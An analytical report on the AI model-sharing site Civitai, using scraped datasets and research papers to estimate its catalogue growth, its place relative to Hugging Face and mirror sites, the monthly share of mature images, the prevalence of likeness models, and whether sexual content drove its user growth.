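Civitai kept other adult content but lost many paying customers. Civitai (2025) said in an October post that payment processors had told it in January to remove all NSFW material or lose card payments, and that the number of people buying Buzz had since fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. It opened a separate worksafe site that accepted cards. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 the company made civitai.com worksafe and moved mature content to civitai.red. Civitai's changelogs, which Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, confirm that both sites were running that autumn.

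## What the data show about Civitai's size, content and central place

Civitai lets outsiders collect its public records automatically, and several research groups have used them to count what the site held. The counts support Maier's account of how fast the catalogue grew. They also show far more sexual content than the company reported, but they can't show whether that content caused the growth.

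Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected records of 87,042 models, 2.74 million images and the network of who followed whom, up to 15 December 2023. Wagner and Cetinic's dataset had 231,252 models and 40.6 million posted images by January 2025. Both groups could collect only what was public and still online at the time.

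### Was Civitai the central repository?

Maier told VentureBeat in December 2023, in the interview that AIPressRoom reposted, that Civitai was receiving 500 new models a day. Wagner and Cetinic's total averages only about 295 a day, but that covers the site's whole life, including its first winter, when few people used it. If the daily number had risen steadily from almost nothing to 500 by the time of the interview, the site would have received about 96,000 models. Wei and colleagues found 87,042 that month, and deletions could easily account for the difference.

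The pace of uploads probably increased after that. The catalogue grew by about 144,000 models between the two collections, or 360 a day, after deletions. Civitai's transparency report lists 320,300 models published in 2024 alone, or 875 a day. That yearly total is higher than the number of models Wagner and Cetinic found for the site's whole history, partly because makers withdrew some models and Civitai removed others. The company may also have counted each new version of a model separately, whereas Wagner and Cetinic's records group versions under one entry.

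Checkpoints made up 8 percent of Wei and colleagues' collection and about 4 percent of Wagner and Cetinic's a year later. Civitai was increasingly a library of adapters. The original models these adapters modified came from companies that often published them on Hugging Face.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, compared Hugging Face and Civitai around the end of 2024. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million models, but only a little over 50,000 made images from text. Civitai had more than four times as many text-to-image models. The researchers also searched both sites for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. (Flux is an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.) After they removed the little-used models, 10,191 remained from Civitai and 5,158 from Hugging Face.

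That two-to-one ratio is a poor measure of the sites' relative size because the filters differed. Civitai models had to be LoRAs with at least 250 lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face models could be of any type and needed 10 downloads a month. The total of 50,000 is a better comparison, and it strongly favours Civitai.

Downloads are harder to compare. The Hugging Face models that passed the filter together had about 6.7 million downloads a month, while Civitai averaged 24 million a month across all its files in 2024. But the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, both original releases, alone had 5 million a month. Many people seem to have downloaded the original model from Hugging Face and the modifications from Civitai.

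Civitai also ranked near the top of its field by web traffic. 404 Media's *Generative AI Sector Analysis* quotes an analyst at Andreessen Horowitz who placed it seventh on a list of generative AI sites. Although the firm had invested in Civitai, the analyst made a sound argument that traffic probably underestimated the site's use, because visitors download models and run them on their own computers.

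### Could another site have replaced it?

Later events suggest how much depended on Civitai. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) used 99 keywords to search eight model-sharing sites for image models that their makers openly advertised for harmful purposes. GPT-5 then classified the results from each model's description. When people checked a sample of 500, the classifications were 90 percent accurate. The study used a broad definition of harmful, which covered any purpose that at least one of seven sites prohibited or restricted. Of the models it counted, 76 percent were for sexual content and 38 percent infringed intellectual property, with some doing both.

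By May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, counting each version and each copy separately, including 10,678 on Civitai and 8,318 on CivArchive. CivArchive is an index that links to models on other sites and to backup copies of their files, and it publishes no content rules. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its own rules, a large number of Civitai's models appeared there at once.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. But a transfer on a single day looks more like a few people copying models in bulk. The backups fit that explanation, since the researchers traced 3,820 files on Hugging Face to just 424 accounts, and two of the collections held the same 9,982 files. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, where the number of new models in the study's categories hardly changed, from 451 in April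 to 446 in May.

Copies on other sites made Civitai's removals less effective. CivArchive still gave access to 997 models that were no longer on Civitai. 404 Media found likeness models on Hugging Face by looking up entries from Wagner and Cetinic's data on an archive site and following its links. But the other sites also relied heavily on Civitai, which was a source for 69 percent of the models that Wang and colleagues found on CivArchive and 93 percent of those on SeaArt, a rival that hosts its own copies.

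Other sites could therefore replace Civitai's old files fairly easily, but had not replaced it as the place where people published new ones. The study covers only models for restricted purposes, whose makers had the most reason to move elsewhere. If they mostly stayed, makers of ordinary models probably did too, at least in the weeks after the April 2025 change.

### How much of the content was sexual?

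Civitai told VentureBeat in December 2023 that "less than 20%" of posted content was PG-13 or above, in response to a 404 Media figure that 60 percent of the site's content was NSFW. According to Goldman, the 404 Media figure dated from June 2023 and was based on 50,000 images. Goldman doesn't explain how 404 Media chose the images or what it counted as NSFW.

The site's own ratings, which run from PG through PG-13, R and X to XXX, are the best check on both. Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG as NSFW, as the company did.

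| Month | Images posted | Rated PG-13 or above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| June 2023 | 251,083 | 51% |
| October 2023 | 388,600 | 55% |
| December 2023 | 661,746 | 56% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

404 Media's figure for June 2023 was about ten percentage points too high, and Civitai's figure for December was just over a third of the true share. Chance can't explain the first error, because a random sample of 50,000 images should come within half a point of the true share. The sample may have included too many popular images, which were more often sexual, or 404 Media may have used a broader definition. Maier objected that June was too early to be representative because Civitai's image generator was still in internal testing, but the share of NSFW images was higher in December than in June.

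*Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) gives nearly the same percentages for October 2023 to April 2024, based on 6.5 million posted images. This is not independent confirmation, because two of the three researchers are the same and most of the monthly totals match exactly or almost exactly. The paper describes its NSFW images as "above PG13", but the matching percentages suggest that it also counted PG-13 images as NSFW.

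An image can be PG-13 for revealing clothes, violence or light gore, so these percentages overstate how much of the site was pornography. Wei and colleagues' data show how much the definition matters. About 72 percent of their images had a tag from a group that included both "nudity" and "sexy attire". They ran the recorded prompts through OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged 27 percent. By the site's ratings, 52 percent of the images posted up to November 2023 were above PG. All three figures are higher than the company's 20 percent.

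Civitai's prompts were also far more sexual than those on other services. On the software's scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.286 for Civitai, 0.007 for Midjourney and 0.005 for Stable Diffusion's Discord server.

### Can ratings errors explain the gap?

Civitai might have given many images a higher rating after Maier's interview. The datasets record each image's rating when researchers collected it, which may differ from its rating when it was posted. But for the December 2023 share to have been below 20 percent at the time, Civitai would later have had to raise 45 percent of that month's PG images, about 238,000, to PG-13 or higher. A change on that scale is possible if the company replaced its rating system, but neither dataset shows that it did.

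A change in the ratings could also explain part of the jump in spring 2024. Between March and April, the number of images above PG rose 57 percent, while PG images rose only 8 percent.

Another possibility is that the software rated too many innocent images as mature. Civitai uses Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinic cite research showing that such classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men, and women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of Civitai's images. But 74 percent of the images of men in that sample were rated above PG, compared with 85 percent of the images of women, so bias against women explains little of the overall share.

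Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings with OpenAI's moderation software on the example images attached to bounties. The two agreed on 77 percent of bounties, but OpenAI's software flagged about 30 percent fewer than Civitai did. If Civitai overrated posted images to the same extent, the true share of mature content for December 2023 would have been about 40 percent, twice what the company reported. This correction is rough because Ghosh and colleagues drew the line at R instead of PG-13.

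The company's figure would be about right for models. When Wei and colleagues collected their data, the site had labelled 9 percent of models NSFW, and 17 percent had a sexual tag. Civitai may have taken the number from the model catalogue, or from what a visitor saw under the default settings. But the statement to VentureBeat was about "posted content", and images outnumbered models by more than thirty to one.

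### What posted images leave out

Users posted only a tiny share of the images they generated. Between October 2023 and April 2024 they posted about 31,000 a day, roughly 1 percent of the 3 million that Civitai said they were generating daily in December 2023. The true share was lower still, because some posted images came from home computers or other services. Posting was much more common by the end of 2024. Users posted 37 million images that year, equal to 6 percent of the 600 million images and videos they generated on the site.

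The unposted images could have been more or less sexual than the posted ones, because people may have kept their most explicit pictures private but may also have discarded thousands of failed landscapes and portraits. The only clue about generated images is Civitai's safeguard for prompts with mature themes, which may have applied to nearly half of all images when it began in December 2023. That is close to the 56 percent for posted images, but the safeguard's definition of a mature theme is unknown.

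No dataset covers what people made at home with the models they downloaded.

### Did sexual content drive the growth?

Sexual models were popular. In Wei and colleagues' data, models that the site labelled NSFW averaged 3,843 downloads, compared with 1,156 for the rest, and received about twice as many tips in Buzz. NSFW models made up 9 percent of the catalogue but, based on these averages, about 24 percent of downloads.

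Wei and colleagues found that 88 percent of NSFW images came from models that the site had not labelled NSFW. A general model can make a sexual picture when the user asks for one, and sometimes when the user doesn't. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted Civitai's ten most popular checkpoints with only the word "woman", most of the results were nude, while the word "man" often produced someone in professional clothes.

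The catalogue's tags give limited support to Maier's description of users who liked fan fiction and cartoons. Half of all models had the tag "character" and 32 percent had "anime", which fits his description, but a model of a cartoon character can serve a fan of the series, someone who wants pornography, or a person who is both. The most downloaded adapters are just as hard to interpret. At least six of the top 30 had plainly sexual names, while ten were "negative embeddings", which people use for every kind of picture to steer a model away from flaws such as deformed hands.

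Likeness models, which depict real people, made up a larger share of Civitai's catalogue than of its use. By January 2025, Civitai had marked 33,804 adapters, or 15 percent, as depicting a real person. Hawkins and colleagues instead counted models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439. These had almost 15 million downloads, about 5 percent of what Civitai reported for all models in 2024 alone. In Wei and colleagues' data, likeness models averaged 582 downloads, against 1,539 for other models, and people used them to make fewer than half as many posted images. The models Hawkins and colleagues counted came from only 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had posted 975.

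Likeness models were downloaded fifteen million times and can do a great deal of harm, but they probably did not bring most people to Civitai. Their share of the catalogue barely changed between December 2023 and January 2025, although they were becoming more common among adapters for the newest models. In December 2024, they made up 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs that Hawkins and colleagues examined.

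The timing suggests that the rise in sexual content in general added to activity on Civitai but did not speed up sign-ups. Sign-ups were fastest in early 2023, when about half of posted images were above PG. They then stayed fairly steady through 2024, while that share rose to 80 percent. Between December 2023 and December 2024, the monthly number of posted images rose more than eightfold, and images above PG made up 83 percent of the increase. PG images also nearly quadrupled, while the number of accounts only about doubled. Civitai would therefore have become busier even without the mature images, but much less so.

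These data don't show what would have happened if Maier had banned sexual content at the start. Some members might have left, and people who disliked the pornography might have joined. The closest thing to an experiment came in December 2023, when OctoML's filter blocked all sexually explicit images on Civitai's generator for a few days, according to Engadget. The share of posted images above PG fell from 58 percent in November to 56 percent in December and returned to 59 percent in January, while the total number of images posted kept rising. Monthly figures are too coarse to show such a brief effect, and people could still post pictures they had made elsewhere.

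Wagner and Cetinic's records include the time of each post, so a researcher could compare those days with the weeks around them. Civitai's internal records would be more useful, because they could show whether people who had made only worksafe images carried on as usual during the block, and whether the others stopped visiting or just waited. The company could also compare new members by the first model they downloaded and the content settings they chose, and see who was still active six months later. If most of the lasting members had come for sexual models, that would be strong evidence that such content drove the growth. If they had come for anime styles and only later tried sexual models, sexual content would look more like something that accompanied the growth.
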